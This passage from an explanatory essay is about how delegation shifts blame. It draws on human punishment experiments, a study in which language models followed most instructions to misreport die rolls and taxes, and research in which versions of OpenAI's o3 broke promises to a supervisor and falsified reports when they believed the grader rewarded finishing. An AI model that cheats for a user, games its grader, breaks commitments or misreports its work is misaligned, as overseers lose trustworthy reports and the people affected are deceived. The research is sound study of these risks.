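| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player left it to the die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person removed more than two thirds of the punishment, and first players delegated more often when punishment was possible (56%) than when it was not (17%). Delegators could expect 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, but the punishers never changed how they punished.

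Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility predicted the punishments in their experiment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions. It starts from the probability of the unfair split before anyone moved and divides responsibility according to how much each player's move raised that probability, assigning none to chance events. At the rates in the experiment, the unfair split had a 39% chance at the start and a 40% chance after the first player delegated. The measure therefore assigns the delegator only about 2% of the responsibility, although the delegator received about a quarter of the two players' punishment. If first players always delegated, it would assign them none, because delegating would never raise the probability above what everyone expected. A designer who used an agent's normal conduct as the baseline would make the same mistake and excuse whatever the agent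 did habitually.

In those games the second player made a real choice, so some shift in blame may be fair. Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, tested an intermediary who might have no choice. One player could split $10 with a poorer player, or sell the right to make the split to a third player. If the seller charged the full $10, the buyer had nothing left to share, so the seller ended up with $10 and the poorer player with nothing, just as if the seller had kept the money. Averaged over 64 participants, the punishment was $5.22 for keeping the money and $4.30 for selling.

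That is a reduction of about 18% for one link that changed nothing, close to the 20% in the worked example. In a smaller test with 24 people, the first player could make an intermediary take the $10 from the poorer player instead of taking it directly, and the punishment fell from $7.67 to $6.38. So people apply something like a distance discount themselves, and a designer who trained a penalty on human ratings of blame might build one in without meaning to. But these were small sums divided among strangers, and results for one link may not hold for seven.

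### Delegating to an AI system

The people who use AI agents can also exploit a rule. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the basic task, participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each 1 reported, rising to six cents for each 6. Some reported the results themselves, and others told a machine how to report them.

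In the main study, the honesty of the 597 participants varied widely with how they gave their instructions. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who delegated to a machine, about 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write an explicit rule for each number on the die, about 50% when they chose a set of examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The figures were almost the same in a second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate.

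Köbis and colleagues think the dial made cheating easier because nobody had to ask for it explicitly. Under the rules above, the user both adds a link and declines to look. A rule that held users answerable only for what they told the agent to do would reward vague instructions, so telling the cold-store agent to "cut costs" would be safer for the user than telling it to "silence the alarm". Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

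Whether the agent is a human or a language model also matters. Human agents complied with only roughly 25% to 40% of written instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well out of date) complied with about 95% in the die task and about 60% in a similar task about declaring income for tax. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best at stopping the models. General reminders about honesty were less effective.

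This weakens the case for ending answerability at another agent's choice. One reason to end it at a human decision is that the human might say no. If the next agent in the chain almost never refuses, its decision protects nobody and gives no reason to hold the person behind it less answerable.

### Whether AI agents learn the rule

With a training penalty, it matters whether the model responds to the rule itself or to the harm the rule stands for. Both usually lead to the same behaviour, so one usually can't tell which it is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate them. In the paper, *reward-seeking* means that a model's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

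Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. This conflict matters because a model told only about the grader's preferences might reasonably assume that everyone else at the company shared them.

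Next, each copy had a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the job only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which the copies broke it, from about 300 runs each:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

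In a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports, the gap was again small early and large late. The late model was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared to be rewarded, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look safer.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, on four versions of the model and 14 coding tests. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those three instead, the results changed comparatively little during training, which suggests that the models weren't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and inconsistent on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

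Training a model to cheat on its tests strengthened the effect of its beliefs about the grader on one coding habit. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, those beliefs changed the habit by an average of 33 percentage points before the training and 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the change rose from 2 points to 15.

These results give a designer good reason to assume that a model may find and use a gap in a penalty, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning. They don't show that released models behave this way, since the o3 versions lacked safety training. The documents also stated outright what the grader would reward, and it would be harder for a model to work out an unstated distance discount from a series of penalties.

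Højmark and colleagues also did not vary how far the harm lay from the model's act. Köbis and colleagues varied how people instructed a machine, and Carro and Lagnado split an imaginary AI into two components, but only to see how people judged it. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether an AI agent puts more steps, people or subagents between itself and the harm when its penalty falls with causal distance. An existing method could test this. Researchers could lead one copy of a model to believe that the grader ignores harm done through other programs, and another copy to believe that the grader penalizes such harm in full. They could then count how often each copy takes the indirect route when the direct route does the same damage.
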